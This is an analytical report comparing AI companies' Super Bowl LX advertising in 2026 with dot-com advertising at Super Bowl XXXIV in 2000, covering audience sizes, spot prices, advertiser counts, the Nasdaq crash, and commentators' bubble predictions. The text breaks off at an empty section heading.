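# AI advertisers at the 2026 Super Bowl compared with dot-com advertisers at the 2000 Super Bowl

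## The two broadcasts and what a bubble is

The Super Bowl is the annual championship game of American football's National Football League (NFL), and its advertising time is the most expensive on American television. In February 2026, companies selling artificial intelligence (AI) bought a large share of that time. Commentators compared them to the internet start-ups (young companies funded mainly by investors) that advertised heavily during the January 2000 broadcast, a few weeks before technology shares began to crash. The comparison is a warning that AI companies may be similarly overpriced and that their value may fall in the same way.

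This report compares Super Bowl XXXIV, broadcast on 30 January 2000 (the 2000 game), with Super Bowl LX, broadcast on 8 February 2026 (the 2026 game). Two of the 2026 advertisers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are start-ups that develop AI. Both make chatbots, which are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the AI boom.

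### The airtime and its audience

Networks sell advertising time in spots, usually 30 seconds long. Fortune reported that a spot in the 2026 game cost $8 million on average. Spots on ordinary television cost far less. According to eMarketer's *The cost of TV advertising is falling, but football ad prices surge*, 30 seconds of *Sunday Night Football*, the most expensive regular broadcast, cost about $1 million in 2024. The most expensive show outside football was *American Idol*, at about $132,000 for 30 seconds.

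Most of the gap comes from the size of the audience. The 2025 Super Bowl drew 127.7 million viewers. Axios' *The year big events came back* (2025) put that year's Macy's Thanksgiving parade at 34.3 million and the three NFL games on Thanksgiving Day at an average of nearly 45 million, both records. Viewers have scattered across channels and streaming services, so a company has almost no other way to reach 100 million Americans at once. NBC had sold all its spots for the 2026 game by the previous September. The audience is also unusually attentive to advertising. Many people tune in partly for the commercials, and news programs replay the popular ones the next day at no charge to the advertiser.

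Nielsen (2026), which measures American television viewing, put the official audience at 88,465,000 for the 2000 game and 125,603,000 for the 2026 game. Part of this 42% rise comes from changes in how Nielsen counts viewers. In 2000 it relied entirely on a panel, a sample of homes whose viewing it tracked. It began to include people watching away from home, such as in bars, only in September 2020, and the 2026 game was the first Super Bowl for which it combined the panel with data from a much larger set of devices. Nielsen initially announced 124.9 million viewers for the 2026 game, then raised the figure because one data provider had failed to collect data properly from its devices that day (*Super Bowl LX Final Viewership Rises to 125.6 Million Viewers*, 2026).

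Nielsen's household rating, the percentage of homes with television that watched, was 43.3 in 2000 and 39.7 in 2026. The 2026 advertisers reached more people but a slightly smaller share of homes. The two broadcasts offered a young company much the same opportunity to become widely known overnight.

### Dot-coms and their money

A dot-com was a company founded in the internet boom of the 1990s that did most of its business through a website. The term comes from ".com", the ending of the web address, which many included in their names. They sold things such as pet food, job listings and greeting cards.

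Most of them lost money, and planned to for some years. They aimed to win customers before any rival did, whatever the cost, and to profit later from a market they would by then dominate. At first, the losses were usually covered by a venture capital fund, which pools money from large investors and buys stakes in young private companies. The fund profits when it sells its stake, usually through an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the general public and lists them on a stock exchange.

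In the late 1990s companies went public early, and doing so paid very well. InternetNews' *A Year To Remember, With Awe*, written at the end of 1999, described billions of dollars in venture funding going to companies on their way to the stock market. Of the 258 internet companies that listed that year, only 28 ended their first day of trading below the price at which they had sold their shares. In December the average first-day gain was 108%. At that rate, a share that the company sold for $10 was worth $20.80 by the close, and the extra $10.80 went to whoever had bought it at the offer price. *IPO pricing in the dot-com bubble* (Ljungqvist and Wilhelm, 2001) called such returns "astronomical". Investors learned from them that they could make money on a dot-com within hours, without waiting to see whether it ever earned anything.

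A company that spends more than it takes in needs a steady supply of new investors. InternetNews counted 59 internet companies that went public in the first three months of 2000 and only six in the last three. A dot-com that had planned to pay for its second year by selling shares now had to rely on the cash it had left.

### The Nasdaq from 2000 onward

The Nasdaq is an American stock exchange where many technology companies list their shares. Its main index, the Nasdaq Composite, covers more than 3,000 companies and weights each by its market value, so the largest companies affect it most.

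| Date | Event | Closing value | Compared with the 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2000 | Last session before the 2000 game | 3,887.07 | 23% below |
| 4 February 2000 | First new record after the game | 4,244.14 | 16% below |
| 10 March 2000 | Peak, 40 days after the game | 5,048.62 | n/a |
| 29 December 2000 | Last session of the year | 2,470.52 | 51% below |
| 9 October 2002 | Low | 1,114.11 | 78% below |
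| 23 April 2015 | First close above the 2000 peak | 5,056.06 | 0.1% above |
| 9 March 2026 | A month after the 2026 game | 22,695.95 | 4.5 times as high |

The close for 10 March comes from ABC News' same-day report, *Nasdaq Composite Closes at 5,048.62* (2000). The year-end value matches Nasdaq's own release, reposted by Mondo Visione, and the date of the low comes from Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. The primary source for 2015 is FRED's *NASDAQ Composite Index (NASDAQCOM)*, a daily series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the 2026 value is also from FRED. The closing values give a total fall of 77.9%, but some accounts put it at 78.4%, which fits the highest and lowest prices reached during trading.

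The index swung sharply in the weeks around the game. *Inflation fears crush stocks* (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2000) reported that bad inflation news sent it down 152 points on the Friday before the game, its second-biggest point drop until then, and that the week was its worst since August 1998. The following week it rose on all five days and gained 9.2% (Bebar, *Nasdaq scores a record*, 2000). From the eve of the game to its peak, it climbed 30%. An investor who was alarmed by the commercials and sold the next morning would have missed most of that gain, but would still have done better than one who held until the end of the year, when the index was 36% below its level on the eve of the game.

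The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2001) confirms that the index fell 39% over the 2000 calendar year and more than 50% from its record. The index moved by at least 5% on 27 days in 2000, compared with seven days in the whole of the previous decade.

### What makes a fall in prices a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what expected profits justify, sustained by buyers who expect to resell at a higher price. If a share will earn its owner $5 a year forever and investors want a return of 10% a year, the share is worth $50, because $5 is 10% of $50.

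Now suppose it trades at $80. A buyer who wants a 10% return needs $8 in the first year. Profits supply $5, so the other $3 has to come from reselling the share at $83. The next buyer pays $83 and needs to resell at $86.30, and the one after that needs $89.93. Profits support only $50 of the original $80 price, and the other $30 has to grow by 10% every year for each new owner to earn 10%. Once buyers stop expecting the price to rise, they have no reason to pay more than $50, and whoever owns the share then loses more than a third of their money.

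Nobody knows future profits, so people argue about whether a bubble exists until it has burst, and sometimes afterward. A very high price may only reflect very high hopes, but some prices make sense only if profits grow very fast. In 2000 many fast-growing companies sold for 200 or 300 times the next year's profits, the fund manager Walter Price recalled in Fortune's *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015). A buyer who paid 200 times profits, received no dividends, and sold a decade later at a more usual 10 times profits would earn 10% a year only if profits had grown about fiftyfold. One company might manage that, but a whole market of them is unlikely to. The stock strategist John Hughes described investors' expectation that they could resell at higher prices in *Wall St. ends a tough year* (Tymkiw, 2000): "We became very complacent that technology was going to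 go up for ever."

An ordinary fall in the market requires no such complacency. If the expected profit in the example drops from $5 to $4, the $50 share is worth $40. The same happens if profits hold steady but interest rates rise and investors want 12.5% instead of 10%. The crash of 2000 was partly a fall of this kind. Tymkiw reported that analysts at the time put higher interest rates first among the causes, since the Federal Reserve had raised its target rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000. The Federal Reserve attributed the plunge in technology and internet shares partly to lower forecasts of near-term earnings and partly to second thoughts about the companies' high valuations.

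Two other details favor calling it a bubble. The Federal Reserve noted that analysts' long-run earnings forecasts had not fallen much and were still very high for technology companies, so investors were paying far less for roughly the same forecast profits. Analysts may have been slow to revise their forecasts, which weakens this point somewhat. The losses were also concentrated in technology, and outside it 2000 was a fairly normal bad year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies in all industries, lost 10.1% that year, but more of its members rose than fell.

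Bankruptcy is a separate matter, because companies fail in every sort of market, including those where share prices are sensible, and a company can survive the collapse of its own shares. A falling share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, though it makes new cash much harder to raise. Pets.com, an online pet shop that had advertised in the 2000 game, closed that November. Amazon, then an unprofitable online retailer, lost more than 75% of its market value in the same year and survived to become one of the largest companies in the world.

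A bubble can also burst when the technology behind it works, as the internet did. Even in December 2000, with the Nasdaq at less than half its peak, the analysts Tymkiw interviewed expected the technology to stay and only the companies with weak business models and little capital to disappear. When the index passed its old record in 2015, Apple, which had been close to failure in 2000, was the most valuable listed company in the world, according to KTVU's *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015). Google, which was still private in 2000, was the second-largest company in the index, and Facebook, which did not exist in 2000, was the fourth.

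The people who bought at the top had been right about the internet, but the index took fifteen years to return to the level at which they had bought, and then only in nominal terms. Fox Business' *By the numbers* calculated that, after inflation, the index would have had to reach 6,908 to match its old peak, some 37% above where it closed that day. The companies in the index were also largely different. The number of technology stocks had dropped from 1,207 to 443, and their share of the index from 65% to 42%. The technology companies in the S&P 500, as a group, were still about 21% below their level of March 2000.

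## What commentators said in February 2026

Funk and Smith (2026) made the boldest version of the comparison in *This year's Super Bowl ads tell you the AI bubble is about to burst*, published on the financial news site MarketWatch on 6 February, two days before the game. They noted that internet start-ups had bought 14 of the 61 commercials in the 2000 game. They wrote that for anyone wondering whether an AI crash was near, Super Bowl commercials "may be the only indicator you need", but admitted later in the article that they "don't put much stock" in them as an indicator.

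Those two statements are hard to reconcile. So is other commentary from that month, because it mixes three claims: that the AI companies' commercials looked like the dot-coms', that the AI commercials were a symptom of a bubble, and, most boldly, that they showed when the bubble would burst.

The 2026 commercials could resemble those of 2000 without there being a bubble, and even if they were a symptom of one, they would not necessarily show when it would burst. Suppose an industry in a bubble fills the Super Bowl with commercials four years running, and its shares crash after the fourth. The commercials were a symptom every year, but an investor who took them as a sign of an imminent crash would have been wrong three times out of four. AI companies had also advertised at the 2025 Super Bowl. Slate's article on the 2026 commercials, whose opening lines appear in Briefly's *The Biggest Star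 of the Super Bowl Isn't an Athlete-or Bad Bunny*, put the 2025 spending of companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google at tens of millions of dollars. It added that even people who follow the industry for a living could barely remember the results.

### How far the commercials looked alike

On the day of the game, VICE's *Super Bowl LX Might Be the Dot-Com Bowl’s Chaotic AI Successor* called the broadcast the "AI Bowl" and the "spiritual successor" to the 2000 game. It based the comparison mostly on mood. It said AI, like the internet in 2000, was changing technology, perhaps too fast, and came with buzzwords that people were already tired of. The dot-coms' commercials had been loud and abstract, and much of the audience did not yet understand the internet, so VICE expected viewers in 2026 to wonder what the AI products did. The article mentioned that many of the 2000 advertisers were gone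 by the next year's game, but its only forecast for the AI companies was that people might one day remember their commercials "in infamy".

VICE wrote before the commercials aired, and a blogger who had watched some of them came away with a different impression. Observational Epidemiology's *The AI and the Super Bowl Commercial Bubble Curse* (2026), posted on 10 February, found "disturbing parallels" with the dot-com years but was reluctant to make too much of precedent. The dot-coms had mostly tried to make their names known, while the AI companies seemed to be trying to persuade people that they would like using the product. The blogger's explanation was that people in 2000 mocked the dot-coms' excesses without disliking what they sold, whereas surveys show that many Americans dislike AI.

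People were already mocking the spending by January 2000. The blogger, like Funk and Smith, recalls an ad for the online broker E-Trade that showed a chimpanzee dancing and then a caption saying the company had just wasted $2 million.

CNN's Chris Isidore, whom Observational Epidemiology quotes at length, also thought the AI companies were answering public hostility, but saw the commercials as selling a kinder and gentler future with AI rather than specific products. Isidore cited a Marist poll from September in which two thirds of respondents believed AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, and about four in ten said they rarely or never used AI tools. In passages that Slashdot's *Do Super Bowl Ads For AI Signal a Bubble About to Burst?* reproduced on 8 February, the Washington Post similarly reported that AI companies had spent more than $1.7 billion on AI-related advertising in 2025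 to sell a future that Americans don't like. The brand strategist Allen Adamson told the Post that advertising has never been able to repair bad feeling about a product.

Isidore and the blogger disagree about whether the AI commercials sold products or reassurance, but neither description fits the dot-com commercials, which promoted new names to people who had no opinion of them. The two groups of commercials were therefore only weakly similar in content.

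Tech Brew (2026) judged Anthropic's commercials, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, the best of the night. The blogger compared the rivalry to Apple's old "I'm a Mac" campaign against the PC, and thought it strange to see from two start-ups that still raise money on the promise of a future product.

The two games were more alike in how many companies from one industry advertised, but commentators on this point relied heavily on one another. The market blog Humble Student of the Markets (2026) and an undated investment newsletter, International Man's *The Super Bowl Top Signal*, say in nearly identical words that 14 internet start-ups bought spots in the 2000 game at $2.2 million each. Both add that Pets.com spent $1.2 million, which is odd because it is little more than half the price they give for a single spot. Both also say that technology companies spent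 twice as much in 2026 as cryptocurrency companies had in 2022. One probably copied the other, or both copied a third source. Their agreement shows that the comparison had become common by then, but it adds little evidence for the numbers.

### The commercials as a symptom

Fortune, in its 6 February preview, treated Super Bowl commercials as a guide to which industries are "flush with cash" in a given year. Isidore used the same phrase for the AI companies and attributed their cash to surging share prices. But an industry can also be flush with cash because it earns a lot, and some of the AI advertisers, such as Google and Amazon, were established companies living on their own profits. To show that there was a bubble, a commentator would also have to show that investors had provided the money because of unreasonable hopes.

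Observational Epidemiology, a blog, suspected that the dot-com and AI commercials were both aimed mainly at investors, to convince them that the product was the next big thing and would soon pay off. If so, the ads were helping to bring in the new buyers that a bubble needs. The blog noted that the dot-coms' payoff came years later than promised. The suspicion fits poorly with the same post's observation that the AI companies were explaining to customers why they might want the product.

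Slate, as quoted by Slashdot, said the commercials had "recession-indicator vibes." It said the biggest AI companies were trading enormous sums with one another, so that one company's share price depended on another's projections, which depended on whether a contractor delivered. Projects to build the necessary infrastructure were meeting resistance and had become riskier investments. Slate also thought the companies were pushing something consumers had not asked for. These concerns would apply even if no AI company had bought a spot. Slate cited the commercials mainly as a sign that the companies were still willing to spend lavishly despite these problems.

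The newsletter International Man read the advertising as evidence of weak demand. It said AI companies were paying influencers $400,000 to $600,000 each to promote AI, and that AI platforms had spent $1 billion on digital advertising in 2025, up 126% from the year before. It questioned whether a truly revolutionary technology would need such a campaign, arguing that people simply started using email and Google's search engine, while crypto exchanges and online casinos have to pay for attention. A Slashdot reader offered Apple's 1984 Macintosh commercial as a counterexample, and wrote that some Super Bowl commercials belong to busts, some to great successes, and most to something in between.

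Funk and Smith make the most developed case for a bubble, though little of it concerns television. Funk is a technology consultant who has written a book on hype and bubbles, and Smith is an economics professor. Their definition of a bubble is close to the one above: each buyer counts on a "greater fool" to pay still more. In their view, this is how investors now price companies that depend on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots.

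Funk and Smith argue that LLMs are not useful and reliable enough for people to pay prices that cover the cost of providing them, so each new customer adds to the losses. If a user costs a company $30 a month to serve and pays $20, a million more users lose it another $10 million a month. Raising the price is hard because LLMs are becoming interchangeable and because rich competitors, such as Google's parent company, Alphabet, sell them too. Funk and Smith think OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to go out of business than to become profitable.

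They anticipate the reply that Amazon also lost money for years before it flourished, and answer that its losses were tiny compared with OpenAI's. They also complain that the industry has revived a favorite dot-com statistic, the number of users. The figure once meant paying users, they write, but the success of Facebook and other social networks persuaded investors to also count users who don't pay.

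The main question is whether customers will ever pay more than the service costs, and a commercial can't settle that. Funk and Smith had been warning of an AI bubble since February 2023, three years before the game, so they were convinced before the commercials aired. When the interviewer in Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble* asked for the "flashing red lights", Smith began with the financial value of investments such as bonds, stocks and businesses. The commercials could add only a date to the warning, and Funk and Smith backed away from giving one.

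### The commercials as a forecast

International Man hedged much less. Its title used the term "top signal", which means a sign that prices have peaked. The newsletter treated the commercials as a contrarian indicator, a sign of public enthusiasm that investors read as a warning that prices will fall. The usual reasoning is that once everyone is enthusiastic, nobody is left to buy.

The newsletter relied on two precedents, the 2000 game and the 2022 Super Bowl. By its count, four cryptocurrency exchanges spent a total of $54 million on advertising in the 2022 game. One of them, FTX, was bankrupt nine months later. Shares of another, Coinbase, fell 70% within a year, and no cryptocurrency company advertised in the following Super Bowl. The newsletter says that it sold its own Bitcoin before the fall and had pointed to the commercials at the time. It thought it possible but improbable that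 AI shares would "defy gravity".

The newsletter's author held a hedge that would pay off if the Nasdaq fell. Besides the commercials, the author saw an omen in Alphabet's plan to borrow money for 100 years, because Motorola had done the same in 1997, just before Nokia overtook it in mobile phones. A writer who looks for such omens can usually find a few, whether the market is about to rise or fall.

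Others came close to a forecast without making one. Tech Brew estimated on 9 February that AI companies had probably spent more than double the cryptocurrency companies' $54 million, enough for at least thirteen 30-second spots at $8 million each. It then noted that FTX had collapsed and that Coinbase had spent the following year fighting regulators, but left readers to draw the inference. Humble Student of the Markets said the ads were reminiscent of advertising "at the top of the NASDAQ bubble" and concluded that history doesn't repeat itself but rhymes. The NASDAQ peaked weeks after the 2000 game.

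Slate listed the most precedents. Besides the dot-coms and the cryptocurrency companies, it named Ameriquest, a subprime mortgage lender that advertised prominently at Super Bowls in the mid-2000s. Ameriquest lent to borrowers with poor credit and folded in 2007, as such loans helped set off the financial crisis. Slate asked whether the AI spending would also "portend a coming pop", and answered only that "we've already seen how this particular game plays out". This forecast can't be proved wrong because it gives no date. Ameriquest is also a different kind of precedent, since it was a single company and the argument about AI concerns a whole group of advertisers.

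Slashdot's readers were blunter. One wrote that Pets.com advertised in January 2000 and was worthless by November, then gave Anthropic and OpenAI until November 2026 and called even that optimistic. Another thought it obvious that AI was a bubble and would burst, but wrote that nobody had any idea when. That position is consistent, and it is close to Funk and Smith's.

Funk and Smith compare the commercials to magazine covers, which some investors also treat as contrarian indicators, though their record varies by magazine. They note that repeated press warnings about an AI bubble had for a time seemed to favor the AI companies, because the financial press so often overreacts. They list six such pieces in The Economist between September 2025 and January 2026, none of them a cover story. By the same reasoning, a week of articles predicting a crash after the "AI Bowl" would be a reason to expect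 prices to rise, so a contrarian would have to choose between betting against the commercials and betting against the commentary on them.

| Commentator | Date in 2026 | Likeness to 2000 | Symptom of a bubble | Sign that it will burst soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk and Smith | 6 February | Yes | Yes, but mainly on other grounds | Yes in the headline, then largely withdrawn |
| Fortune | 6 February | Yes, as an industry with money to spend | No | No |
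| VICE | 8 February | Yes | No | No |
| Slate, as quoted by Slashdot | By 8 February | Yes | Yes | Hinted |
| Tech Brew | 9 February | Compares with 2022 instead | Hinted | Hinted |
| Observational Epidemiology | 10 February | In part | Suspected | No |
| Humble Student of the Markets | February | Yes | Yes | Hinted |
| International Man | After the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The argument in numbered form

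None of these commentators sets out the whole argument. Its strongest version takes the best part of each:

1. AI companies crowded the 2026 game as dot-coms had crowded the 2000 game.
2. Most of the dot-coms that advertised in the 2000 game failed soon afterward.
3. A crowd of spots from one new industry marks the peak of a bubble in that industry.
4. The AI advertisers share the dot-coms' weaknesses.

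Conclusion: an AI bubble is about to burst.

Nearly everyone quoted above asserts premise 1. International Man gives the most specific version of premise 2, that eight of 11 start-ups were bankrupt or had sold themselves for very little within a year. A few sentences earlier, however, it counts 14 start-ups. Premise 3 comes mainly from International Man and partly from Slate, and premise 4 comes mainly from Funk and Smith. Humble Student of the Markets adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and two smaller advertisers, Genspark and Wix, all spend more cash than they take in.

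If premise 3 holds without exception, premises 1 and 3 are enough to establish the conclusion, because there was a crowd and a crowd means a peak. Premise 2 then serves as evidence for premise 3, with the 2000 game as the main example. If such crowds only tend to appear near a peak, which is the most anyone could infer from two or three broadcasts, the probability of the conclusion depends on how often a new industry has crowded the Super Bowl without suffering a decline afterward.

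Premises 2 and 4 make an analogy. The dot-coms failed because they had certain weaknesses, and the AI advertisers have the same ones, so they will probably fail too. This argument needs no rule about commercials and would apply just as well to a weak company that had never bought one. But it predicts that particular companies will fail, whereas the conclusion is about prices across an industry. It also gives little indication of timing.

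The words "about to" therefore depend on premise 3, which Funk and Smith very nearly drop. Without it, they would still have an argument that AI companies are overpriced, but they were already making that argument in 2023.

The conclusion also needs a deadline, because without one it could never be proved wrong. The commentators' examples suggest one. The Nasdaq peaked 40 days after the 2000 game and was far lower by the end of that year. Pets.com closed that November, and FTX went bankrupt nine months after its Super Bowl commercial. On the same timetable, AI shares would peak around 20 March 2026 and be far lower by the end of the year, and the first well-known AI advertiser would close in about November.

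## Which companies advertised, and how they are counted

By any single counting rule, dot-coms took up a much larger part of the 2000 Super Bowl broadcast than AI did of the 2026 broadcast. The claim that AI companies crowded the 2026 game as dot-coms had crowded the 2000 game usually rests on two figures that were counted differently. Internet start-ups bought 14 of the 61 spots in 2000 (23.0%), and AI accounted for 15 of the 66 in 2026 (22.7%). The 14 are companies that began as internet businesses, with one spot each, while the 15 include commercials that brands made with AI for unrelated products.

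### The dot-coms of 2000

The figure of 14 counts only companies that started on the web, such as Pets.com, the job site Monster.com and the health site WebMD. It leaves out five advertisers that were older than the boom but put a web address in their spots: the broker E-Trade, the encyclopedia publisher Britannica, the staffing firm Kforce, the software company MicroStrategy, and Electronic Data Systems (EDS), which ran computer systems for other companies. Adding them gives 19, the number of internet companies that *HotJobs In, But Dot-coms Shying Away From Super Bowl XXXV* (Naraine, 2000) reported in October 2000.

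Neither number is quite right for testing a claim about a bubble. The strict rule excludes E-Trade because of its age, although its business in 2000 was online share trading. The looser rule includes EDS, which people would not have called a dot-com.

Some accounts give a total of 21 by adding two companies that bought time before kickoff: Computer.com, a help site for new computer owners, and OurBeginning.com, which sold wedding stationery. Both also advertised during the game and were already among the 14, so this total counts them twice.

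The figure of 17 dot-com advertisers comes from ClickZ's *Bully for the Super Bowl?*, which gives the number, and Salon's *Fumble.com* (2000), which names 17 companies. Salon's list shares 15 names with the list of 19. It leaves out EDS, MicroStrategy, the tax site e1040.com and the online postage seller E-Stamp.com. It adds Oxygen, which was launching a cable channel along with its website, and WebEx, an online meeting company whose spot ran only in major markets. Salon's article later mentions a survey of viewers that covered another advertiser, DowJones.com.

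Counting spots instead of companies raises the total again, because the 19 companies bought 22 spots during the game. E-Trade ran three and MicroStrategy ran two. Counts from before the game are less reliable because they rest on plans. ClickZ's *Internet Firms Dot Coming to the Super Bowl*, relying on a USA Today report, said that dot-coms had taken 12 to 15 of the 61 slots and that Monster.com and HotJobs.com had two each, but lists of the ads that aired show one each. MarketingProfs (2000), citing a report from two days before the game, expected around 20 dot-coms.

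According to the trade magazine SHOOT, 17 of the 36 companies that advertised in the 2000 game were dot-coms, or 47%. Dot-coms had a smaller share of the spots because most could afford only one, while brands such as Budweiser bought several. Salon counted only three dot-coms with national spots in the 1999 game.

Most of these figures mix start-ups with larger companies. The Hustle's *The year startups took over the Super Bowl* counts start-ups separately and finds 11. It defines a start-up as a company that is less than five years old, has no corporate parent and relies on money from early investors. An advertising executive quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Dotcoms sweep Super Bowl ads with Web-style wit* gave a similar number before the game, wondering whether the audience could absorb "10 or 12 new brands".

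### The AI advertisers of 2026

The figure of 15 comes from iSpot, which measures television advertising. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* describes the 15 as commercials that "were either for AI companies or were made with AI". EMARKETER's *AI took center stage at Super Bowl LX* likewise says that iSpot's share, rounded to 23%, includes commercials partly or fully created with AI. Tech Brew did not make this distinction when it reported that nearly a quarter of the ads were "about AI".

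The clearest example of the difference is Svedka, a vodka brand whose spot showed two dancing robots. AI generated nearly all of the ad, but Svedka's business depends on selling vodka. Counting it as an AI advertiser would be like counting a brewery as a dot-com advertiser in 2000 because it edited its commercial on a computer.

AdImpact, which also tracks advertising, counts Svedka separately in *Most Streamed Super Bowl Ever*. It found 12 AI-related commercials from 11 other advertisers. Amazon and Wix each appear twice, because Amazon also owns Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, and Wix also owns Base44. The other seven are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Genspark and AI.com, so nine owners paid for the 12 commercials. Marketing Brew's article names the same 11 advertisers. Counts of about ten AI companies are therefore consistent with AdImpact's, and iSpot's count of 15 is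 broader.

AdImpact's 2026 list omits Salesforce, a business software company, although AdExchanger's *AI Made A Record Play During Super Bowl LX* reports that the Salesforce spot promoted an AI assistant, Slackbot. AdImpact had included Salesforce among its five AI advertisers for 2025. Its claim of a 140% increase over that year also seems to compare 12 commercials with five advertisers, two of which, Salesforce and Meta, had run more than one spot. If we count advertisers in both years and include Salesforce, the number rose from five to 12. That is fast growth, but slower than the rise in dot-com advertisers from three to 17.

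Axios' *AI, super drugs and smart glasses* gives the highest count, 16, but it covers all kinds of technology companies. Axios included every technology company that had a national spot on ordinary television during the game and had released or teased its commercial by 5 February. The count therefore includes Squarespace, which sells websites and whose commercial showed the actor Emma Stone failing to buy her own domain name. Because of the cutoff date, the count describes an expected lineup.

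### A recount by one rule

The argument from 2000 is about young companies that depend on investors, so the most useful count covers only them. An advertiser qualifies if it relies mainly on investors' money, is not owned by another company, and used a national spot during the game to promote an AI product. The table applies this rule to AdImpact's 11 advertisers and Salesforce. Information about owners and products comes mainly from iSpot's guide to the advertisers and Sullivan's (2026) list in *2026 ad tracker*.

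| Advertiser | Owner | Product in the spot | AI start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | Claude, a chatbot | Yes |
| OpenAI | Independent | Codex, a coding assistant | Yes |
| Genspark | Independent | An assistant for office work | Yes |
| AI.com | Kris Marszalek, head of Crypto.com | Personal AI agents | Yes, with some doubt |
| Base44 | Wix | A tool that builds apps from plain descriptions | No |
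| Wix | Listed company | Wix Harmony, a website builder | No |
| Amazon Alexa | Amazon | Alexa+, a voice assistant | No |
| Ring | Amazon | A camera feature that finds lost dogs | No |
| Google | Alphabet | Gemini, a chatbot | No |
| Oakley Meta | Meta, with the eyewear brand Oakley | Smart glasses | No |
| Microsoft | Listed company | Copilot, an assistant for office software | No |
| Salesforce | Listed company | Slackbot, a workplace assistant | No |

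The result is four start-ups, compared with 11 in 2000. AI.com is a doubtful case because it appears to be funded by its owner, who made his name in cryptocurrency, rather than by outside investors. Base44 is only two years old but already has a parent company.

Three other companies come close to counting as AI advertisers. Rippling, a private company that sells software for running a business, bought a spot in the game, but its commercial made fun of outdated software and did not sell AI. Ramp, which makes software for tracking expenses, advertised before kickoff. The public broadcaster KQED mentions a contest by Artlist.io, an AI video platform, which offered $60,000 for the best commercial made by a subscriber, but neither AdImpact nor Sullivan lists Artlist as a national advertiser. Counting all three would still leave the total well below 11.

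The Hustle's rule is stricter than the table's because it has an age limit. Applying that limit to 2026 would leave only Genspark and perhaps AI.com, since OpenAI was about ten years old at the time of the game and Anthropic about five. Dropping the limit for 2000 could only increase the count of 11. If the same rule is used for both years, the gap is therefore at least as wide as four against 11.

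| Rule | 2000 game | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Usual figures, with different definitions | 14 of 61 spots (23.0%) | 15 of 66 spots (22.7%) |
| Spots for the new technology from companies of any age | 22 of 61 (36%) | 12 of 66 (18%) |
| Start-ups, at one spot each | 11 of 61 (18%) | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| Share of all advertisers | 17 of 36 (47%) | 11 of about 70 (16%) |

The last row is the roughest estimate because Sullivan's list of about 70 advertisers for 2026 includes some that bought only streaming or pre-game time. Even if a third of the advertisers on the list did not belong, AI companies would make up less than a quarter of the rest. In the second row, counting Salesforce would raise the 2026 share to 20%, and dropping EDS would lower the 2000 share to 34%.

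Premise 1 is therefore only loosely true. AI was a prominent theme of the 2026 game, and NBC's head of sports advertising told Axios that technology and AI companies were its fastest-growing category. But most of the companies promoting AI were established ones such as Google and Amazon, which could have paid for the airtime without an AI boom. Nearly three times as many start-ups advertised in 2000 as in 2026.

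### What the airtime cost

Reported prices for the 2000 game vary almost as much as the counts. ClickZ put the average at about $1.9 million for 30 seconds while the network was still selling the last tenth of its spots. Salon and E-Commerce Times' *Was $2.2 Million Per 30-Second Spot Worth It?* (2000) both give $2.2 million. Infoplease's *Super Bowl Commercials are Dot-Coming* gives an average of $2.3 million, with some companies paying as much as $3 million. Late buyers probably paid more, which would explain part of the spread, and companies negotiated their own deals. LifeMinders.com, an email reminder service, paid $2.1 million, according to The Hustle.

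Other spots were much cheaper. Computer.com paid $3.5 million for three, or about $1.2 million each, but two of them ran before the game. WebEx paid $1.2 million for its spot in major markets. Two newsletters reported the same price for Pets.com's national commercial, but that figure is more plausible for a partial purchase like WebEx's.

The total usually given for dot-com spending on the 2000 game is $44 million. At $2.2 million each, that would buy 20 spots, whereas 14 would have cost only $30.8 million. It would buy 23 spots at $1.9 million or 19 at $2.3 million, still more than 14. At $2 million, it would buy exactly 22, the number the 19 companies ran during the game. The $44 million must therefore include spending by older companies such as E-Trade, and quoting it alongside the figure of 14 start-ups combines two different counts.

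The average spot in 2026 cost about $8 million. NBC Sports' *2026 Super Bowl Commercials* (2026) cites a USA Today report that some sold for $10 million, $2 million more than the top price the year before. Axios reports that some cost more than $10 million.

Much of the increase in spot prices since 2000 is inflation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose roughly 93%, from 168.8 in January 2000 to about 325 in January 2026. In 2026 dollars, a $2.2 million spot in 2000 cost about $4.2 million and a $1.9 million spot about $3.7 million. After adjusting for inflation, an average spot in 2026 therefore cost about twice as much as an average spot in 2000, and a $10 million spot cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much.

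The larger audience in 2026 offsets some of this increase. An advertiser that spent $2.2 million on the 2000 game paid about $25 per thousand viewers, or $48 in 2026 money. One that spent $8 million on the 2026 game paid about $64, a third more after inflation. The true increase per viewer was probably larger, because Nielsen's figure for 2000 left out people who watched away from home.

The dot-coms also seem to have raised ad prices more than the AI companies did. Infoplease reports that the average spot rose 44%, from $1.6 million in 1999 to $2.3 million in 2000, and attributes the increase to wealthy internet companies. In 2026 the top price rose 25%, from $8 million to $10 million, and AI companies were a smaller part of the demand.

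The four AI start-ups, however, spent about as much in total as the 11 dot-com start-ups did in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Before the game, iSpot listed a 60-second spot for OpenAI, a 30-second spot for Anthropic, and a 30-second spot for Genspark that would air twice. AI.com bought 30 seconds. At the average price of about $8 million for 30 seconds, and assuming that a minute costs twice as much, these spots would total about $48 million. Eleven dot-com start-ups paying $2.2 million each would have spent $24.2 million, or about $47 million in 2026 dollars.

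Incumbents spent even more. Amazon and Google each planned a one-minute ad, Meta planned two half-minute ads, and Ring, Wix and Base44 planned one half-minute ad each. Those ads cost another $72 million in total, not counting Microsoft's and Salesforce's.

### What the dot-coms' spots said

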